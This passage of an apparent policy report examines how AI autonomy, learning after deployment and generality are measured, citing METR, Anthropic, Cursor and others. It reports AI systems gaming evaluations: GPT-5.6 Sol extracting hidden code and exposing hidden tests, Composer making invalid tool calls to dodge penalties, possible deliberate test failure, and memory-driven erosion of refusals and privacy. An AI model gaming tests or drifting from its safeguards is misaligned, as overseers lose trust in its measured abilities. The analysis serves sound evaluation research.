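| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 52 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

A rule that applied to models "able to do one-hour tasks" would therefore cover this model if it required 80% reliability, but not if it required 90%. The 99% horizon also depends on the slope, *b*. It would be 49 minutes if *b* were 2, and a little over one minute if *b* were 0.6. Two models with the same four-hour headline figure could therefore differ fortyfold in the length of the tasks that someone could safely leave to them.

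The success rate a rule should use depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A hacker can run an agent again after a failure, so a 50% success rate is enough. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers unsupervised would find even 99% too low, because one payment in a hundred would go wrong.

Time horizons are hardest to measure at high success rates. METR publishes them only at 50% and 80%. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could make the estimate unreliable.

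The shape of the curve is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. The 10-minute figure in the example falls within this range, where a tiny change in a model's success rate would shift its 99% horizon a long way.

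METR found that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest, so the 50% figure doesn't mean an even chance on every task. An owner who knows which tasks a model reliably completes can therefore depend on it for some that are well beyond its 99% horizon.

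### The latest figures

Horizons have quickly grown too long for the test to measure reliably. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite that January but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In May it warned that it considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

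In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer, and in another it added code to its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests.

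| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold could have defended either verdict from the same runs. Counting the cheating as failure also perversely lowers the autonomy score of a model that breaks rules when left alone.

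The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. METR draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks and attempts were included. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit, an extra penalty term that had affected its published figures (METR, 2026).

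But this procedure treats the human times as exact, when they are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off by the typical difference between testers, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

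This is a problem for a threshold, which depends on the level and not the trend, but it may matter less than it seems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's latest estimate that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, and an error of 2.3 times amounts to about four months of progress, so a developer would be judged to have crossed the threshold that much too early or too late.

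That estimate comes from a new suite of longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. Faisal puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this suite at about a work week. The tasks are again long enough to test the leading models, but most of the human times are now estimates, because long tasks take so much work to time. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail.

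For some of the strongest models, METR has fallen back on judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, relying mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic told it. It thought the model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert opinion, and applying a threshold stated in hours requires a numerical estimate.

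### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

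Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks that Epoch's staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

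The kinds of failure are more informative than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had difficulty identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for unsupervised operation because an agent that can't tell when its work is poor has no reason to stop and ask for help.

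Not all the results were bad, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The results also come from only one organisation, which set its own standard. Much of its work is research and writing, so a company that wanted routine code might have been happier with the models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared real-world horizons with estimates on METR's scale, using data OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the real-world horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, by Faisal's account. The METR-scale estimates for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long. However, Naam extrapolated those estimates from Epoch's index because METR had not measured the models directly. Employees also hand over some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. The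 gap is probably real, because OpenAI itself reports worse results on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

For a safety threshold, the size of the gap depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer is similar to METR's tasks, since the attacker knows at once whether it worked, but running a research programme or a company is not. An agent could therefore become a dangerous hacker sooner than we would predict from its horizon, and become able to run a laboratory by itself later than we would predict.

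### How long people leave agents alone

The time horizon describes what a model could do if someone let it. To study what people actually let models do, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its own models in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The interactions came from Claude Code, its programming agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build their own products. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API data it could see only separate actions, and it had Claude judge how risky and autonomous each one was.

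The median turn in Claude Code, meaning the unsupervised stretch from a user's message until the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so it probably reflects users' growing trust and more ambitious projects as well as better models.

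New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems. The agent also stopped itself to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it.

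Anthropic estimated that 73% of actions on its API came from agents with a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, every million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. The estimates depend on Claude's reading of limited context. Anthropic can tell that a customer's software has an approval step, but not whether the person approving an action has read what they are approving.

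At the time, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Comparing that horizon with the longest turns, which lasted 45 minutes, somewhat overstates the gap, because the horizon measures how long tasks take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. An agent that works five times as fast as a person does almost four hours of human work in 45 minutes, so the gap may have been small for the longest turns. It was still very large for the median turn, which lasted 45 seconds.

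Usage figures of this kind arrive only after release, and only the company that runs the model has them. Two other methods can classify a system beforehand. The five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which resemble the levels used for self-driving cars, depend on the role that the developer designs for the user:

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
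| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user when it is stuck or a step needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or switch it off |

These levels are easy to understand, and a developer can choose one at the design stage. However, they don't measure stakes, so an observer-level agent that sorts holiday photographs has the same rating as one that trades shares.

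Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, proposed reading the agent's code instead. Most agents consist of a model and a program around it that passes it instructions, gives it tools and controls when a person is consulted. Assessors score that program on the impact its actions could have and the oversight built into it. They tried this on applications made with AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building agents. An inspector can quickly find the AutoGen setting that controls whether the agent asks for human input at every turn, only when it is about to finish, or never.

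Inspecting the code takes little effort and avoids the danger of running a risky agent to test it. It also accounts for the stakes, which Feng's levels omit. But it shows only what the program permits, so an agent whose code requests approval at every turn will get a high score for oversight even if its owner has written a second program that always approves.

### A long horizon with little autonomy, and the reverse

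A lawyer might use GPT-6 Astra to check contracts one clause at a time and accept or reject every suggestion. The model can finish tasks that take a person a week, but in that office it never acts alone for more than a few seconds. On Feng's scale the lawyer is an operator. A capability threshold based on task length would still cover the model. That makes sense if the worry is that someone will steal it or that another customer will give it more freedom, but task length greatly overstates the risk in the lawyer's office.

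The opposite happens when a company gives a weak model a lot of freedom. An online shop could let a small model issue refunds all year with nobody checking. Its horizon might be a few minutes, because each refund is a short and separate job. A thousand refunds in a row do not count as a long task under METR's definition, which requires a single piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves. Yet the shop has much the same problem as Knight, because if a customer discovers a phrase that always produces a refund, the model could give away a great deal of money before anyone looks at the accounts.

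Improving METR's suite would not fix this, because the refund model really is bad at long tasks. The model is dangerous because of its permissions and the amount of work it does, and only a measure of how it is used would detect that danger.

### What a threshold could count

Task length is the obvious unit, and some companies' safety frameworks already use it. Developers can measure it before release, which is a major advantage. A usable threshold would have to specify the success rate, the kind of task, the tools the model gets and how cheating is treated, since each of these can change whether a model crosses it.

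Developers could also change the result on purpose. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks in an earlier version of the suite covered the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Many were hacking puzzles or machine-learning exercises, so a company could train its model on similar ones and raise the model's horizon sharply with one or two extra successes. If a score above some threshold triggered new safeguards, a company that wanted to avoid them would want a low score instead. That would be easier to produce, because the company could give the model poor tools or too little computing time, or test it before the last stage of training. METR guards against some of this by tuning its setup on practice tasks and checking that the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

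A model that can tell it is being tested could also fail on purpose. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. Nothing suggests that Sol failed on purpose, but the cheating shows that a model's score does not always reflect its ability.

A second possible unit is the length of an unapproved run, meaning the time or number of actions between one human decision and the next. This better captures what went wrong at Knight, and logs can record it. Time alone would be a poor measure because Knight's 45 minutes would look no worse than a long turn in Claude Code. A limit on the number of actions, or on the money they could move, would have stopped the router within seconds.

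A limit on the time between approvals would be easy to evade, however. If the limit were 30 minutes, a company could show an employee an "OK" button every 29, or divide a long run among several agents that each stay under the limit and pass their work to the next. A rule that counted only approvals would also cause difficulty for honest companies. Anthropic's experienced users approved less and intervened more, so they would look careless under such a rule, though they may have been supervising better than the beginners who clicked "yes" to everything. Regulators could test the supervision itself by occasionally planting a bad action and checking whether anyone stops it.

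The third candidate is reversibility. An agent might work freely as long as it could undo its actions, and need consent for anything permanent. This puts human attention where it is most useful, and would rarely interrupt people if Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is roughly right. Unlike a time limit, it would also let a harmless agent work all night.

The weak point is the definition of "reversible", because the company that wants fewer interruptions will usually decide which actions count. Many actions can be reversed only at a loss. Knight could cancel out each unwanted purchase with a sale, but those sales were how it lost its money. A series of harmless steps can also have a permanent effect. An agent that deletes one old backup can rely on the others, but once it has deleted them all, nobody can restore the data.

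## How is learning after deployment measured?

A test result describes an AI system as it was on the day of the test, so it gradually goes out of date if the system keeps learning. Measuring adaptivity requires finding out how much the system's behaviour changes between tests, either by testing repeatedly or by forecasting the change. Researchers can already do repeated testing on a modest scale, but work on forecasting has barely begun.

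### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, classifies systems by where they store what they learn.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | The assumption behind most testing |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | In wide use |
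| Storage-based | Notes or files that the system can write and read later | Across sessions | In wide use |
| Parameter-based | The model's weights, or the structure of the agent | Across sessions | Mostly research |

A system can combine several of these. For example, a chatbot with a memory feature learns within each conversation and carries some of what it learned into the next.

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stated, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, that learning through changed weights had not reached frontier models at scale. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is still true, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

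At least one specialised product comes close. Composer is a coding model made by the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains it on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. For an earlier model that suggests the next piece of code, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

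Composer is hard to place on the scale. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider because, unlike learning in use, they are not continuous and automatic. That would exclude OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which took months of collecting ratings and retraining. Composer is also released as a series of tested versions, but a new one can come out several times a day. If an outside evaluator needed two weeks to examine one version, more than 60 newer ones could be released in that time.

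### States, profiles and paths

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its internal state, *z*, which covers everything that can affect its next answer: earlier messages, stored memories, weights. After each turn, an update rule *U* produces a new state:

z<sub>new</sub> = U(z, x, y, r)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the system's output and *r* is the feedback. The system then draws its answer to the next input from a probability distribution, p(answer | z, x), which depends on both the state *z* and the input. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers.

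*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) gives an example that fits this scheme. A customer service agent handles a complaint (*x*), offers a refund (*y*) and gets a good rating (*r*). It saves this experience to memory, and after enough similar cases it starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. The agent's weights haven't changed, but *z* has.

The state is too large to inspect directly, and the states of different systems can't be compared, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile, much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than their genes and life histories. The profile includes capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests). As the system learns, its profile changes along a trajectory. Two copies released on the same day will follow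 different trajectories because they interact with different users.

A profile leaves out individual facts and permissions. An agent could score the same on every trait as it did at release but have since saved a customer's password in its notes and gained a tool for sending email.

The paper lists five ways in which a path can go wrong:

- Guardrails weaken, so the system complies with more harmful requests.
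- A change in one tendency alters another. Rewarding a "Nerdy" personality, for example, made one model more likely to mention goblins.
- The system gets better in one domain at the expense of others.
- Improvement in one skill unexpectedly improves another, possibly a dangerous one.
- Abilities decay, as when accuracy falls in a very long conversation.

Ordinary use can cause any of these. A coding assistant that works for a security researcher may become skilled in hacking techniques as it gets better at its job. An attacker could also cause them on purpose, for instance with a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions. So far, researchers have seen guardrails and abilities weaken within sessions. For the other levels, Pacchiardi and colleagues rely mainly on analogies with deliberate retraining, including the goblin case.

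### What learning does to safety

Qi and colleagues gave an early warning in 2023, when they showed that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, could damage the model's safety training even when users meant no harm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a reason to control updates.

Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in models that train themselves. In one method, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model they tested was less safe afterwards. They repeated the training and measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety fell gradually, so there was no single bad update for a developer to remove. A self-trained computer-use agent also began carrying out harmful instructions and clicking on phishing sites, which it had not done before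 the training.

Stored memory can weaken an agent's safety as much as new weights can. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down the strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with notes, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

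The content of the lessons may not have caused the drop in refusals. An agent that reads a long list of coding tips before every request might refuse less often whatever the tips say.

Counting an agent's mistakes over time is a misleading way to measure learning after deployment. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment using the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Mistakes accumulated as an agent with memory worked through the emails, but also for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

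The researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 requests, with learning switched off. They counted a violation only if the agent's answer was unsafe, an agent without memory answered safely, and the unsafe content came from the stored material. There was no attacker. In a typical failure, an office assistant used one patient's records in a reply to another patient.

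In simulated medical and university offices, the share of requests that led to violations rose to between 30% and 50% when the memory design searched the agent's whole history. With designs that favoured recent material, it mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary office, because the researchers picked requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

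They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Every test included the same risky note, and only the amount of routine material around it varied, up to 20,000 tokens. Violations increased with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. Harmless material was enough to make the agents less careful, which supports the simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords or similar secrets in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another. That is a difference of only about four out of 20 test requests, but it suggests that measuring the model alone would not be enough.

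Memory can also make a system safer or more useful, depending on what it contains. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), records of completed tasks made agents more vulnerable to attack. Records of refusals made them safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests. *Membrane* (2026) added a memory to a program that screens requests to an AI agent. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals fell from 56.9% to 33.5%. On another test, the program still blocked about 90% of the plainly harmful requests.

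Further training before release has mixed effects as well. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, use "continual learning" for this different process, in which they took an open model and trained it for legal, tax and journalistic work. A related project, Snowdon, retrained the same model to change its values. Higher scores are better:

| Safety test | Original model | Thomson | Snowdon |
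|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 85.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 42.2 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Average | 71.4 | 83.6 | 68.7 |

Thomson's average safety score improved by 12 points even though two of its three scores fell. A rule based only on that average would have counted this as progress, even for someone mainly worried about attacks.

### Forecasting the path

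Ideally, evaluators would retest a system each time it learned something. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general system that learns separately from each user. They propose running many copies through long series of simulated sessions before release, in what they call trajectory elicitation sandboxes. Evaluators would write some of the inputs, simulated users would supply others, and sometimes the system would choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and measure each copy's profile. Testing 200 copies at 20 points each would take 4,000 rounds of testing, compared with one for a frozen model.

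A monitor trained on the results would then use a system's present state and upcoming inputs to estimate its future profile, such as the chance that refusals will fall below some level next month.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues have built something similar for a much easier problem. Their monitor uses what an agent has just retrieved from memory to predict whether the agent's next answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university, but roughly half of its alarms were false. It also predicts only one answer ahead.

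Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that longer forecasts may be impossible. One reason is chaos, the property that limits weather forecasts. In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting states grows exponentially:

d(t) = d(0) × 2<sup>t/T</sup>

In this formula, *d* is the difference and *T* is the time it takes to double. If the difference doubled every 10 sessions, it would be about 1,000 times as large after 100. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only 33 sessions.

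Measurement is also difficult because a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, which mathematicians call attractors. An agent's stored memories influence what it retrieves and stores next, so a habit can reinforce itself. If every simulated run starts near a good pattern, the evaluators may never discover a bad one.

Simulation can't rule out a danger, although one bad run is enough to prove that it exists. If 300 simulated runs all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as about 1% with 95% confidence, which would mean 10,000 bad outcomes among a million users. This estimate also assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones. Attackers would behave differently from the simulated users, and the system might also detect the sandbox and behave differently in it.

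Nobody knows how much today's systems have these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing existing memory features now to find out, and designing future systems to be easier to forecast. For example, a developer could limit how much a system learns before its next test, or add a switch that stops learning and restores an earlier state. The researchers acknowledge that companies would be free to ignore this advice.

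### When do the weights need to change?

Text in a memory file is easier to read and delete than a pattern spread across billions of weights. If text were always good enough, regulators might reasonably discourage learning through weights.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers from Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or a written playbook, and others changed its weights. The researchers tested the model on every task after each stage of learning and measured forgetting with a quantity called backward transfer:

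BWT = average over earlier tasks of (score at the end − score just after learning that task)

A negative result means later learning damaged earlier learning. An evaluator could use the same calculation for safety by treating refusal of harmful requests as one of the earlier tasks. If a model refused 98% of these requests after its safety training and 90% after a year of use, that task would contribute −8 points.

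No method was best at everything. When the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn, one method of rewriting its instructions improved its financial answers by almost 40%, but the model lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels changed the model's weights while keeping it close to its previous version.

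The same caution was a drawback when facts changed. Given updates from Wikipedia, the method corrupted facts that should have stayed the same, and its score on those facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights in response to rewards, handled new facts better but did badly at predicting share prices, where the rewards were mostly noise.

A written playbook alone raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step jobs in an email program from 32.4% to 46.5%.

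The researchers concluded that rewriting instructions is not enough in most of these settings. A larger model might do more with rewritten instructions alone, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems. But the result gives developers a commercial reason to want weight updates, even if instructions are easier to supervise.

### Certifying a change in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a way to update weights without repeating every test. They calculate a range for each weight such that any combination of values within the ranges meets a chosen standard. In symbols, they look for the largest region *T* in which

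expected φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where θ′ is a possible set of weights, φ measures failure, such as the error rate on an old task, and δ is the highest failure rate allowed.

Suppose one weight is 0.40 and its certified range is 0.35 to 0.47. If new training would raise it to 0.52, the method sets it to 0.47 instead. The guarantee holds whatever the new data contain, so even poisoned data could not push the model below the standard. The method could suit regulators that approve certain changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices.

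To find the ranges, the method calculates the worst output that any permitted combination of weights could produce. It widens the ranges while keeping this worst case within the limit. It must also allow for having only a sample of test cases. For a failure rate, the measured worst case has to be below δ by at least

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where *N* is the number of test cases and β is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%, the measured worst case would therefore have to be 1.1% or less.

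The method is still far from certifying a chatbot that learns. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and on frozen language models with one added trainable layer that classified text. In deeper networks, the worst-case estimates become so pessimistic that the early layers can hardly change.

Safety can also limit learning. In one image test, the certified model reached only 20% accuracy on its next task. It reached 73% when sample data from that task showed which weights needed room to change, but companies rarely know in advance what their systems will need to learn.

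The guarantee covers only the chosen standard, so a model certified to keep refusing one kind of request could still start giving bad medical advice.

### Quickness at learning something new

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptivity in the other sense, which is how efficiently a system works out an unfamiliar task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that when it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%.

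A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would be weak evidence about drift, because a model can solve every puzzle and still carry nothing into the next session. Learning within a session and drift across sessions may still be connected, because a system that learns more from each experience could also change more once it has a memory. This could be tested by giving several models the same memory feature and the same year of simulated work, then checking whether those with the highest scores drifted most.

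### Could learning change a system's goals?

The experiments so far concern behaviour such as refusing requests and protecting private data. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a system's goals could also shift, and describes three ways this might happen.

In the first case, the system learns the wrong lesson from its work. Developers can choose training tasks carefully, but they don't control what customers will reward. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their employer pays them for billable hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical case in which users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason. A model that learned from their satisfaction would gradually refuse less, even if no one attacked it.

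Composer provides some evidence for this. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because that avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The engineers noticed and corrected both problems, and they argue that real users make cheating harder to hide. That is probably true of broken code, but a user who gets help with something the model should have refused is unlikely to complain. Both examples show changed habits, which are weaker evidence than a changed goal would be.

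Second, an agent might reflect on its values and revise them. It might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, decide that one matters more, and save that decision. A chatbot without memory would lose the conclusion when the conversation ended. This is largely conjecture, and the essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect on their goals in this way.

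Values could spread between agents that share a memory or weight updates. In the nearest observed case, the spread was indirect, with some chatbot personas persuading users to post text online that helps other people bring out the same persona. Agents working on a project together already share instruction files, but the essay gives no example of harmful goals spreading this way.

Evaluators could test for such changes without settling whether a model really has goals. They could give the model the same choices at intervals, such as whether to deceive a customer to make a sale, and see whether its answers moved in a consistent direction.

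### What a threshold could be stated in

A rule could set duties by level of learning, with extra duties for any system that stores memories and more for one that changes its weights. This rule would be easy to apply because developers know the level before release. But the level is a poor guide to severity, since written notes alone cut one agent's refusals by 45 points. It is a better guide to how hard a change is to undo. A company can delete a bad note, but removing one bad lesson from the weights may mean restoring an old version and losing everything the model has learned since.

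A limit on the size of the change would address the concern more directly. Measuring how much the weights have changed takes little compute but is unreliable, because some weights barely affect the output and others affect it a lot. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let their certified ranges grow for too long, most of the growth seemed to be in unimportant weights.

A better approach would be to repeat a fixed set of behavioural tests and require a full review if any important score fell too far. Learning would have to be off during the tests, or the system might learn to pass them. The test set would also have to be large. On 100 requests that the system should refuse, a fall in refusals from 99% to 97% is two extra failures, which could easily be chance.

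Regulators could also make test results expire after a set number of interactions or amount of new training. This requires no measure of drift, but the right interval depends on the agent's design. An agent that uses only its most recent notes might safely go much longer between tests than one that searches everything it has ever stored.

It also matters whether what a system learns is shared across users. If it is, one bad lesson can reach everyone at once, but evaluators have only one version to test. With private memories, a mistake affects fewer people, but a million users may have a million slightly different systems. Cursor can test each new version of Composer before releasing it to customers. Nobody runs a comparable check on a chatbot's private notes about one person, which may have built up over a year of daily conversations.

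## How is breadth of competence measured?

To measure generality, an evaluator has to decide which tasks count as different kinds and how well a system must do each. Researchers have made these choices differently, so a model that looks broad on one measure can look uneven on another.

### Success against difficulty

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) argued that many accounts of AI risk conflate generality, capability and control. To separate generality from capability, they plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and call the result an "agent characteristic curve". The area under the curve represents the system's capability, and the steepness of its fall represents generality.

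Suppose that tasks come in five levels of difficulty, and two agents have these success rates:

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3 |

The agents are equally capable on this measure, but A counts as more general because it has no gaps up to its limit. B succeeds at some tasks at every level of difficulty but fails at 40% of the easiest ones, so it might be a specialist that solves every problem about words and none about numbers.

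Real curves are often too jagged to have a clear slope. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore replaced steepness with a quantity they call spread:

S = √(2M − C²)

Here *C* is the capability, and *M* is the same area with each success weighted by task difficulty. Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread. If each level is one unit wide, *M* is 4.5 for A, so its spread is √(9 − 9) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For B, *M* is 7.5, so its spread is √(15 − 9), or about 2.45, and its generality is about 0.41.

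The researchers applied this measure to a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns scored well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the type they were built for and missed easy series of other types.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the curve doesn't show whether a system can work in very different domains. If testers gave a chess program only chess problems, it could get a perfect generality score by solving every problem up to some level of difficulty. The score also depends on how testers define difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared programs that classify flowers, switching between two reasonable definitions changed which program was the most general.

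Generality in this sense can be reassuring because if A can do level 3 tasks, it can also do level 2 tasks, whereas B could fail at a task of any level.

### Control as reliability

By control, Burden and Hernández-Orallo mean how reliably and deliberately an agent acts, not whether people can oversee it. Their example is an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into pits. They measure its control as

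control = H<sub>max</sub> − H

where *H* is the entropy of the squares it visits, a measure of how unpredictably it moves, and H<sub>max</sub> is the highest entropy possible. An agent that heads straight for the goal scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

They expect more control to lower risk, because an agent that wanders less is less likely to fall into a pit. This is plausible, but the example supports it only where the risk is already small. The measure counts only grids in which the agent usually succeeds, and a pit traps the agent permanently. An agent that reaches the goal 95% of the time can therefore fall into a pit at most 5% of the time, however much it wanders.

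Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that reliability also helps only if the agent is doing something safe. Knight's order router, for example, carried out an obsolete function very reliably.

### Counting domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures breadth across ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the main model of human abilities behind modern intelligence tests.

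| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date, but no newer ones seem to exist. The website by Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores for only the same two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores.

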